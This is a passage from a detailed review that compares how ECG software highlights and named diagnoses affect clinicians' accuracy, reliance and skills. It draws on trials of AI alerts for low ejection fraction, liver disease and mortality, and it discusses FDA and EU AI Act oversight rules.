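|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
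| Viewing time spent on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Felt autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |
| Felt competence (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.84 | 2.94 |

Only the difference in accuracy between no support and a written diagnosis was statistically significant. The reported p values imply a margin of error of about 16 percentage points on each comparison. Marks may therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 25 points or lowered it by six. The advantage of a diagnosis over marks could be anywhere from about zero to 31 points. The researchers also lost two physicians' answers to technical errors. Each form had three ECGs, so the 10-point gain from marks amounts to less than a third of an ECG per physician.

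The test also favoured the written diagnosis. Physicians could have scored 100% by copying it, whereas with a highlight they still had to work out the answer. Yet they lost a fifth of the available points even with the correct diagnosis in front of them. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some rejected it because they couldn't find the evidence on the tracing, in which case showing marks and a diagnosis together might help. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) offers some support from a simulated clinical setting outside ECG reading, where written explanations led to severe over-reliance on AI advice but could be helpful when combined with highlights on the image.

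Real software makes mistakes, and if it gave enough wrong names, marks would do better. This estimate favours marking by assuming that the marks are always right and that every wrong name leads the doctor to a wrong diagnosis. With the Würzburg figures, accuracy would be 66% with marks and 80% × r with names, where r is the share of names that are right. Names would do better if more than about 83% of them were right. If a wrong name lowered accuracy only from 56% to 48%, roughly the drop among the non-cardiologists in Brno, that threshold would fall to about 56%.

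These thresholds are rough because the accuracy figures behind them are uncertain, and they weight all mistakes equally. They do suggest that, if the software is good, the argument for marking must depend on rarer and more serious errors, on what doctors can check, or on doctors' skill, rather than on average accuracy.

### Looking longer without reading better

The marks changed where the physicians looked. Among the 18 physicians with usable eye-tracking data, the share of viewing time spent on the relevant segments rose from 31% to 50%. But physicians who spent more of their time on those segments were no more accurate, whichever form of the ECG they were reading.

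One explanation is that the physicians were already looking in the right places but didn't recognise what they saw. In *Interpretation of a 12-Lead Electrocardiogram by Medical Students*, students looked more at the abnormal parts of a tracing, such as raised ST segments, whether or not they read it correctly. A highlight would show students like these where to look, but they need help interpreting what they see.

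Longer looking can even be a sign of difficulty. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Eye Movements and Electrocardiogram Interpretation Accuracy*, Davies, Brown and colleagues (2016) tracked the eyes of 31 practitioners reading 11 ECGs. On average, people who misread an ECG looked at each lead for longer than those who read it correctly. The two groups also moved their gaze between leads differently on five of the 11 ECGs. When the ECG showed a STEMI affecting the front and side of the heart, people who read it correctly moved their gaze more often among V1 to V4, where the ST elevation was greatest. Highlights on several leads might encourage that kind of comparison, but the Würzburg measure of total viewing time couldn't detect it.

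Marks seem more useful when finding the abnormality is the hard part. Hall (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without AI support. With the AI, they looked longer at the areas containing lesions, and their AUROC was 4% higher, but their sensitivity, specificity and reading time didn't change. Radiologists already know why a suspicious spot matters once they find it, but a doctor who sees a raised ST segment on an ECG still has to distinguish a heart attack from pericarditis.

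The written diagnosis in Würzburg raised accuracy without changing the share of time physicians spent on the relevant segments. Some may have accepted it without checking, or a brief check may have been enough. Some said they had interpreted the ECG themselves before considering the diagnosis. The experiment can't show how many did so, because the software was always right and accepting its diagnosis unchecked would also have produced correct answers.

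### Whether marks leave judgement freer

Physicians felt least autonomous with marks, which is the clearest challenge to the case for marking. After each set of three ECGs, they answered two questions about autonomy and two about competence. They rated their autonomy significantly lower with marks than with no support. They also rated it lower with marks than with a written diagnosis, but that difference could easily have been chance. Their ratings of competence didn't differ significantly.

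Many physicians said the marks were distracting and hard to ignore. Some felt biased towards the highlighted segments or struggled to follow their usual routine for reading an ECG. This fits the worry of P04, the Manchester consultant, that drawing attention to one area would mean neglecting another. Doctors see coloured marks as soon as they look at the tracing, whereas they can leave a written diagnosis until last. However, physicians who preferred the marks said they could assess the ECG more quickly and independently with them than with a written diagnosis.

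Fourteen of the 23 physicians preferred the written diagnosis. Of the other nine, five preferred no support and four preferred marks according to the paper's text, but its table has these figures the other way round. The paper also reports that more than 80% preferred some form of support, which fits only the table, so marks probably came second.

The statistics for autonomy contain another mistake. The paper reports an F value of 1.98 with a p value of 0.010. F compares the differences between conditions with the random variation in the answers, and a value of 1.98 would give a p value of about 0.15 here. The reported effect size corresponds to an F of about 5.1, which fits the p value of 0.010. The F value is therefore probably a misprint, and the result still holds.

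Still, feeling autonomous is different from judging independently, since a doctor could feel free while accepting whatever the software prints. To measure independence, a study has to include some wrong outputs, and the Würzburg physicians saw none. They also had no patient histories, so they couldn't combine the finding with knowledge of the patient, which is what supporters of marking most want clinicians to do. The autonomy questions were written about life in general, not medical work.

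The experiment's marks were coloured highlights without words, not named findings such as "ST elevation, V2 to V4". They were also chosen to fit a known diagnosis, whereas an anomaly detector would have marked harmless oddities too and might have been more distracting. The study tested 23 physicians from one hospital, and the researchers hadn't fully balanced the order of conditions. The results give good reason to doubt that marks leave judgement freer than named diagnoses do, but they are too weak to show that named diagnoses leave it freer.

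### When a mark is missing

No published ECG experiment appears to have tested what happens when marks are wrong or missing. The Siena experiment came closest, but its faulty explanations were in words and accompanied a named diagnosis.

ECG software does produce misleading highlights. Riek and colleagues showed clinicians heat maps from a network that detects blocked arteries, with colours indicating what had influenced its result. The maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes, and clinicians found the maps only slightly helpful. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that methods for making such maps had limited reliability and gave results that varied between versions of a model.

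Mammography provides better evidence, because radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas and leaves them to decide what they mean. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used a program that normally marked about 90% of cancers. An earlier trial with 50 readers had found that its marks made no significant difference to their average accuracy. The program had missed too few cancers in that trial to show how often readers err when the program does, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the program had missed.

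Twenty readers saw the cases with the program's marks, and 19 other readers saw them without. They decided whether to recall each woman for further tests. The table shows how often they were right:

| | With marks available | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal case with marks | 92% | 87% |
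| Normal case with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers recalled fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers with the software as without it. They had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, but this did not prevent the drop. Excluding six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, readers recalled 33% of unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

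The missing marks may not explain the whole drop. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer normal cases, so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. If the nine-point gap for correctly marked cancers reflects a general difference between the groups, subtracting it leaves about 16 points of the 25-point gap for unmarked cancers, but only four of the 13-point gap for wrongly marked ones.

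Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had the same 10 experienced British readers interpret 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and then six weeks later with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. On the 14 cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

False marks had no such effect. On normal cases that the program had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which the program placed three marks. Six of the 10 readers had flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with the marks. Because the AI reading always came second, the experiment can't rule out that readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by then, which would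 both lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a missing mark could mislead readers in two ways. They may search an unmarked image less carefully, or they may notice something doubtful and assume it is harmless because it isn't marked. Taib's eye-tracking data fit the second explanation better. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That difference is hardly enough to explain why the number of cancers they detected fell by nearly half, but the rate doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

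Treating an unmarked ECG as probably normal would often be sensible. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 ECGs are abnormal, the Shanghai group's detector, set to catch 90% of the abnormal ones, would leave 649 unmarked, only 10 of them abnormal. A doctor who hurried through them would seldom be wrong, but nobody else would be likely to catch any abnormal ECGs the doctor missed.

Lowering the threshold would reduce the number of missing marks but add false ones. Taib and colleagues' results suggest that readers can dismiss false marks fairly well, though doing so takes extra time. According to AuntMinnie, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. The extra time may be acceptable for an ECG in a clinic, but less so in a busy emergency department.

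The software failed more often in these mammography experiments than it would in routine use, because the researchers deliberately included many errors. In routine use, the benefits can outweigh the missed cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two people. Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with the AI.

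Software that names diagnoses can also miss things, and a printed "normal ECG" may reassure a doctor at least as much as a tracing without highlights. So although the mammography results show that a doctor can defer to software that never offers a diagnosis, they don't show that marking is worse than naming.

### What doctors stop practising

Doctors learn to interpret ECGs by reading many of them. Davies and colleagues mention a standard of competence that requires reading at least 500 tracings under expert supervision. One clinician interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues said that experience gives readers "a bit of instinct and gut to rely on". The interviewees disagreed about how named diagnoses would affect this learning. One participant, P04, feared that doctors would stop practising interpretation, while others thought reliable diagnoses could help with training.

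In a search up to August 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss only in colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others.

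The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

This result is worrying for supporters of marking, because the software only marked spots for doctors to judge, yet doctors found less when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less focused without it.

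But the software may not be the cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres took patients from their waiting lists instead. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't account for. Detection with the software switched on was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference wasn't significant after adjustment. If doctors had only lost unaided skill, the software should have returned detection to at least its old level.

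The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, to about 28%. An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a lower one even if nothing has changed. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient was the same before and after, so any drop in detection seems to have involved less serious growths.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, so if the effect is real, the doctors may just have been paying less attention, which would be easier to reverse. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that when software takes over one part of the examination, doctors may shift their effort to other parts. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails, for example by scheduling regular work with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń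 and colleagues describe their study as generating hypotheses that need to be tested in proper trials.

The colonoscopy software searched for polyps, and doctors seemed to get worse at searching for them on their own. If ECG software has a similar effect, doctors who use marks might become worse at noticing a raised ST segment but keep their ability to work out its cause. Doctors who use named diagnoses might lose practice at both. Nobody has tested these predictions.

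### Learning from a reason or from an answer

Junior doctors are more at risk of never acquiring a skill than of losing an established one. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from AI advice while using it. They asked members of the public which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each nutrition fact came up in three questions. The first tested what people already knew, the second came with help and the third tested what they had learned.

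A simulated AI that was always right helped people in a different way in each of three experiments. In one, people saw the AI's answer with an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat". In another, they answered first, then saw the same advice and could change their answer. In the third, they saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the improvement still possible. For example, people who improved from 50% to 67% correct would score 0.34, because they gained 17 of a possible 50 percentage points.

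| Form of help | Improvement while using it | Learning | Learning with no AI, told only right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms helped people choose correctly at the time, but only the explanation alone led to significantly more learning than no AI. A repeat with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina think people learned because they had to use the explanation to reach an answer, and that people who were given the answer could skip the reasoning.

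Answering before seeing the AI's advice didn't help people learn, which suggests that human-first reading may not maintain skill. But people who answered without AI and were then told whether they were right and why also learned well (0.35 in the second experiment). This gives some support to using named diagnoses as teaching aids, provided the student answers first and then sees a confirmed diagnosis. The diagnosis on an ECG printout usually hasn't been confirmed when the clinician reads it.

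The results support marking only in part, because a plain highlight shows where to look but not what the highlighted shape means. The explanation "Avocados are a significant source of fat" gives people a fact they can use again. An ECG equivalent would be closer to "the ST segment is raised in neighbouring leads, which can indicate a blocked artery", without stating that this patient has one.

The task was also much easier than reading an ECG. People chose between only two meals, so the explanation almost revealed the answer, while a raised ST segment fits several diagnoses. They took the test in a few minutes and had no patients depending on them. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than those who didn't (0.39 against 0.26), so tired doctors on a night shift may learn less than these figures suggest.

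### An experiment that could settle the comparison

A better experiment would compare no support, marks with a description of the finding, a named diagnosis, and the finding and diagnosis together. One real program should produce every form of support, so that its mistakes affect all of them. If it mistakes early repolarisation for a heart attack, one doctor would see "heart attack" and another would see a mark on the ST elevation that led to that diagnosis. If it misses a blocked artery, neither the diagnosis nor the mark would appear.

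Each ECG should come with the patient's real history, and researchers should judge the answers against evidence such as an angiogram or blood tests, not just a cardiologist's opinion of the tracing. Both junior doctors and specialists should take part, and they should read some ECGs without the software so that researchers can tell which mistakes it caused.

The experiment would need far more readings than the one in Würzburg. If doctors' scores varied as much as they did there, a study with three ECGs per form would need about 100 doctors for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between marks and names. Having each doctor read 30 ECGs per form would make the comparison more precise. If the program were wrong 10% of the time, the 100 doctors would also produce about 300 readings of wrong outputs for each form. That error rate is close enough to real use that doctors wouldn't expect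 a mistake on every other tracing.

The main result should be how often doctors reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones, with serious errors counted separately. Missing marks and missing diagnoses should also be counted separately, because the mammography results suggest they do the most harm. Reading time should be measured too, since a design that works only when doctors have ten minutes per ECG won't help in an emergency.

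Skill would take longer to study. Hospitals could randomly assign junior doctors to use marking software, naming software or neither for a year, and test everyone without software at the start and end. The Polish study had no comparison group, so other changes that winter may have contributed to its results. In one part of the test, doctors should look for the abnormality on a plain tracing, and in another they should be given the finding and the patient's history and asked for the diagnosis. If marking weakens detection and naming weakens interpretation, scores on the first part would fall in the marking group and scores on the second part in the naming group.

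## Conditions that clinicians cannot see on the tracing

Choosing between marks and named diagnoses makes sense only if a reader could recognise the abnormality on the tracing. Some newer software detects conditions that leave no sign known to cardiologists. Clinicians cannot check such a result against the tracing, and a highlight would only point to a stretch of curve that looks normal. They still have to decide whether to order a test that could confirm the condition.

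### Signals that no reader recognises

The best-studied hidden condition is a low ejection fraction, which means the left ventricle pumps out a smaller share of its blood than normal with each beat. Doctors usually measure ejection fraction with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. According to *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021), up to 6% of people may have an ejection fraction below 50% without symptoms. Early treatment can improve the heart's pumping and reduce the risk of heart failure, but scanning everyone would cost too much.

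Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained a network on the ECGs of 44,959 patients, each paired with an echocardiogram. Because the labels came from the echocardiograms, the network could learn ECG patterns that no cardiologist had noticed. In another 52,870 patients, it detected an ejection fraction of 35% or less with an AUROC of 0.93. Siontis and colleagues list other networks that detect an inherited thickening of the heart muscle or the level of potassium in the blood.

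An echocardiogram can't always show whether a positive AI result is wrong. In the Mayo study, patients with a positive AI result and a normal scan were four times as likely to develop a weak ventricle, over an average of 3.4 years, as patients with a negative result. When the scan is normal, the doctor therefore can't tell whether the software made a mistake or picked up damage before the pumping weakened.

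### What EAGLE found

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the results of the EAGLE trial, which tested Mayo's network in ordinary primary care from August 2019 to March 2020. The researchers randomly assigned 120 care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals either to receive the AI results (181 clinicians) or to work as usual (177). The software analysed ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure.

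*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) describes the short report that clinicians saw in each patient's record. A negative report required no action, while a positive one suggested an echocardiogram and triggered an email to the patient's primary care clinician. Clinicians who neither ordered the scan nor gave a reason for declining received more emails.

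| | Usual care | With AI results |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,068 | 11,573 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction (50% or less) | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Patients with a positive AI result | 664 | 692 |
| Had an echocardiogram | 38.1% | 49.6% |
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction | 14.5% | 19.5% |

The AI results led to about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients within 90 days. The margin of error is wide, ranging from 1% to 61% higher odds of a diagnosis.

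Clinicians followed about half of the positive AI results with an echocardiogram. In the usual-care group, 38% of flagged patients had one even though their clinicians never saw the result, so the alert changed the decision for only about one flagged patient in nine.

The extra scans were worthwhile, because they found a low ejection fraction about as often as the scans clinicians would have ordered without the alerts. The patient counts in *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* imply that about 38% of the scans of flagged patients found the condition under usual care, and about 39% with the AI results. If the 349 flagged patients who had no scan had the condition equally often, about 135 of them went undiagnosed. The true number is probably lower, because clinicians had good reasons not to scan some of these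 patients.

The alerts don't seem to explain the whole gain. About 35 of the roughly 58 extra diagnoses were in patients with a positive result, and the other 23 or so were in patients with a negative result, for whom the system sent no email. This split is approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Some of the gain probably came from chance or from clinicians thinking about heart failure more often.

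A negative result also did not rule out heart disease. About 108 of the 243 new diagnoses in the AI group were in patients the software had not flagged, though most of these cases were mild. The software had flagged about three-quarters of the 102 patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

### Why clinicians left alerts alone

Barry, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, interviewed 29 clinicians from the five EAGLE teams that followed the alerts most and the five that followed them least. All 29 could correctly explain what the software did, and the two groups of teams raised much the same concerns.

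Some clinicians ignored alerts because they knew the patient. One received an alert for someone with end-stage liver failure and immediately doubted it was valid. Another got alerts for patients with known heart disease and said, "After the first couple of doing that, I started almost disregarding." For a patient undergoing cancer treatment, the treatment might reasonably take priority over a scan. Although these clinicians couldn't judge the software's reading of the ECG, they had the information about the patient that the software lacked and that was needed to decide whether a scan would help.

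Other reasons for not acting on an alert had nothing to do with the patient. The email usually arrived when the patient wasn't there, so acting on it could mean an extra half-hour phone call. It went to the primary care clinician even when an emergency department had ordered the ECG, and some clinicians didn't know whether following it up was their job. One disliked the idea of cold-calling somebody to say "I think you might have heart failure" because a computer had flagged it. In the trial's figures, an alert ignored for lack of time looks the same as one rejected after careful thought.

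Mayo researchers later compared clinicians who often followed the recommendation with those who seldom did. Those who often followed it ordered at least 64.3% of the recommended echocardiograms, according to Cardiovascular Business. They were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction, Mayo Clinic reports, and tended to have less experience with medically complex patients. Age and years in practice made no significant difference.

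Clinicians who order more scans will find more disease, whatever their judgement is like. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reluctant clinicians were too stubborn to use a good tool, or whether they skipped the right patients. Clinicians with more complex patients may also have had more alerts that were pointless to pursue.

### The same alert in a hospital

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar alert on 13,631 inpatients in Taipei whose doctors were not cardiologists. The study allocated patients to groups by medical record number. When the software rated a patient in the alert group as high risk, a message appeared on the doctor's screen.

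New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5% of patients, but doctors did not order more scans. They scanned a smaller share of flagged patients with the alert (231 of 629, or 37%) than without it (248 of 583, or 43%). Yet 34% of the scans in the alert group showed a low ejection fraction, compared with 20% in the group without alerts.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alert led doctors to consult a cardiologist more often. Consultation rates for flagged patients were 29.3% with the alert and 23.5% without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the share of scans that found the condition also rose, from 18% to 32%, among flagged patients whom no cardiologist saw. The alert puts all flagged patients in one category, so it doesn't explain how doctors got so much better at choosing which of them to scan.

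The researchers also changed the main outcome. They first registered a trial of 84,000 patients that would count ejection fractions of 35% or less over 90 days, and updated the registration in October 2024, more than a year after enrolment ended. The change matters because the two groups had the same number of the most severe cases, with the paper's figures adding up to 18 patients in each group with an ejection fraction of 30% or less. The extra diagnoses were mostly of moderate weakness, which is still worth treating, but the trial as first registered might have had a less favourable result.

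*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE and the Taipei trial with a Nigerian trial in pregnant women and new mothers. AI screening raised new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian trial is a poor fit because everyone in its AI group had an echocardiogram at the start, which would have found more cases even if the software had been useless. The paper rates the evidence for extra diagnoses as high certainty in its text but low certainty in its table. It also reports that 19.5% of EAGLE's positive results were correct, but this is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, and half of those flagged did not have an echocardiogram. Among those who did, the share was about 39%.

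These trials haven't shown that earlier diagnosis helps patients, although it should. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the Taipei trial was designed to measure benefits such as longer survival. In Taipei, about the same share of patients died within 30 days with the alerts (4.3%) as without them (4.5%). *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* does not yet recommend widespread use because the benefit is unproven, clinicians have limited trust in the software, and its results come without explanations.

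A larger American trial that might have added to the evidence was meant to cover more than 32,000 clinical encounters across several health systems, using software that Anumana developed with the Mayo Clinic. The registry entry, Anumana's *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists the trial as terminated with 11,610 patients and gives no reason.

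### Liver disease from a heart test

In the DULCE trial, software searched ECGs for hidden signs of advanced liver disease. *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Duong, 2026) describes the trial's design, which involved 98 care teams and adults who had an ECG for ordinary reasons and had no known cirrhosis or other advanced liver disease.

EMJ's *AI ECG Screening Improves Liver Cirrhosis Detection* reports that clinicians with access to the AI results found liver fibrosis, or scarring, in 1.7% of all patients, compared with 0.5% under usual care. Among patients with a positive result, the figures were 8.4% and 1.1%. The effect was much larger than in EAGLE, probably because few doctors would think of testing someone's liver after an ECG. EAGLE's clinicians already had other reasons to scan more than a third of the flagged patients.

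An alert therefore seems to make the most difference when the doctor would not otherwise have considered the condition. In those cases, the doctor is also least able to question the software. Medical Dialogues' *AI-Enhanced ECGs Doubles Detection of Advanced chronic Liver Disease* reports that clinicians followed DULCE's alerts unevenly, so they made fewer diagnoses than the estimated frequency of the disease would suggest.

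### An alert that names no condition

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Taiwan of software that estimates from the ECG how likely a patient is to die, without naming a condition. The software warned the doctor when a patient's score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About 10% of emergency and hospital patients scored above this level because they were sicker than the reference population.

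The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The reduction came mainly from high-risk patients, whose risk of death was 31% lower in the alert group. High-risk patients in the alert group also received more intensive care.

This is the most impressive trial result in this section, and it needs to be replicated. The confidence interval for the overall reduction in deaths runs from 1% to 30%. Deaths from heart disease among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, a drop so large that chance probably exaggerated it. If each group had about 800 high-risk patients, roughly 19 died of heart disease in one group and one or two in the other. Lin and colleagues say they don't yet know exactly how the alerts reduced deaths. Many of these researchers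 could also profit from sales of the software outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

The warning gave doctors even less to check than an alert about a hidden diagnosis does. After an alert about low ejection fraction, doctors can use an echocardiogram to see whether the ventricle is weak, but no single test can show whether a patient will die within 90 days. In the control group, a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), so the cause of the danger could be almost anywhere in the body.

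After this alert, the doctor has to go back to the patient and work out what is wrong, which is partly what supporters of marking want. But the alert indicates only that somebody should look more closely, without giving the doctor a finding to start from as a mark does. It resembles the urgency classes of the Utrecht network, except that a trial of the alert has measured patient outcomes.

### Products on sale

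Several companies sell software that detects a low ejection fraction. Cardiovascular Business reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Anumana's program after a study of 16,000 patients, in which it had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. Vidmar, Wagner and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0% for another cleared program.

Given those figures, Anumana's program would produce many more alerts than EAGLE's clinicians received. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The program would flag about 17 of them and 161 of the other 980, so only about one in ten flagged patients would have an ejection fraction that low. EAGLE's software flagged about 60 patients in every 1,000, and clinicians left half of those without a scan. Some of the 161 would have milder heart weakness, and clinics can raise the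 pre-test probability by using the program only on people at higher risk.

Money may also affect how widely clinics use these programs. In June 2026 the company HeartSciences added a cleared program from Bunkerhill Health to its ECG platform. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, pays hospital outpatient departments about $136 per AI assessment, according to the company's figure reported in Hodson (2026). At one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened, that is almost $28,000 per diagnosis, not counting the cost of scans. This could still be good value if early treatment prevents enough heart failure.

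### How the rules classify these results

In 2023 the FDA created a category of medical device called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software, which includes programs that detect a low ejection fraction. Under section 870.2380 of the US device regulations, this software suggests how likely a patient is to have a cardiovascular condition, for "further referral or diagnostic follow-up". The regulation describes the result as a basis for further testing and not as an output of diagnostic quality, so a doctor shouldn't diagnose a patient from it alone.

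The category fits EAGLE's alert well, because the diagnostic test was the echocardiogram that the alert recommended. Taiwan's mortality alert would fit less easily, because the definition is written for software that identifies a particular condition.

Another American rule determines whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software for health professionals only if it meets four conditions. The FDA's guidance on decision-support software, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies them. One condition is that the software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a system such as an ECG machine. ECG software does not meet this condition, whether it marks a raised ST segment or names a heart attack, because both require analysing the signal.

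Another requirement is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, rather than rely mainly on the software. Software that marks visible findings could come close to meeting this requirement, but software that detects hidden conditions could not, because a doctor can't check a pattern just by knowing that a network found it. The law thus distinguishes results that doctors can check from results that they can't, but ECG software is a device either way.

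Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the clinician's role more directly. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, as is usual for diagnostic software.

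Article 14 doesn't yet bind the makers of such devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2, 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

The article's requirements are harder to meet for hidden conditions than they may appear. A clinician can always override an alert by not ordering a scan, as EAGLE's clinicians did about half the time. But the article is about effective oversight, and a clinician who cannot tell right alerts from wrong ones may override the wrong ones no more often than the right ones. A warning in the manual about automation bias wouldn't change that. It would help more to tell clinicians how often similar alerts have proved correct in patients like theirs, and which patients the developers left out of their tests.

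### Whether the word "notification" matters

No published ECG trial appears to have shown some clinicians an AI result labelled a "notification" and others the same result labelled a "diagnosis". The trials show only what clinicians do with notifications.

In EAGLE, clinicians left half the flagged patients without a scan, despite repeated reminders. That may be because the report only recommended considering a scan, but the interviews suggest that workload, confusion about who was responsible, and what clinicians knew about the patient mattered at least as much. Clinicians also had to respond to the reminders by ordering the scan or explaining why not, so in practice the result was more than a notification.

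Negative AI results could also do harm by discouraging doctors from ordering a scan. In the mammography experiments, readers missed more cancers when the software had not marked them. The trials show no sign of a similar effect. The published figures imply that EAGLE's clinicians scanned about 17% of unflagged patients with or without the AI results, and in Taipei the share was about 14% in both groups. This is reassuring, but EAGLE's clinicians may hardly have noticed the negative results, which the system didn't email. Barry and colleagues found that clinicians rarely opened the report in the record, even after an alert.

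A trial could test the label cheaply, because only the wording would have to differ. One group of clinicians would see "low ejection fraction detected", another would see "notification: consider an echocardiogram", and a third would see the same notification with the share of such alerts that scans had confirmed. Researchers could then compare how many patients in each group had a scan and how many of the scans found the condition. They should also count the patients who started heart failure treatment without a scan, since the notification wording is meant to prevent that mistake.
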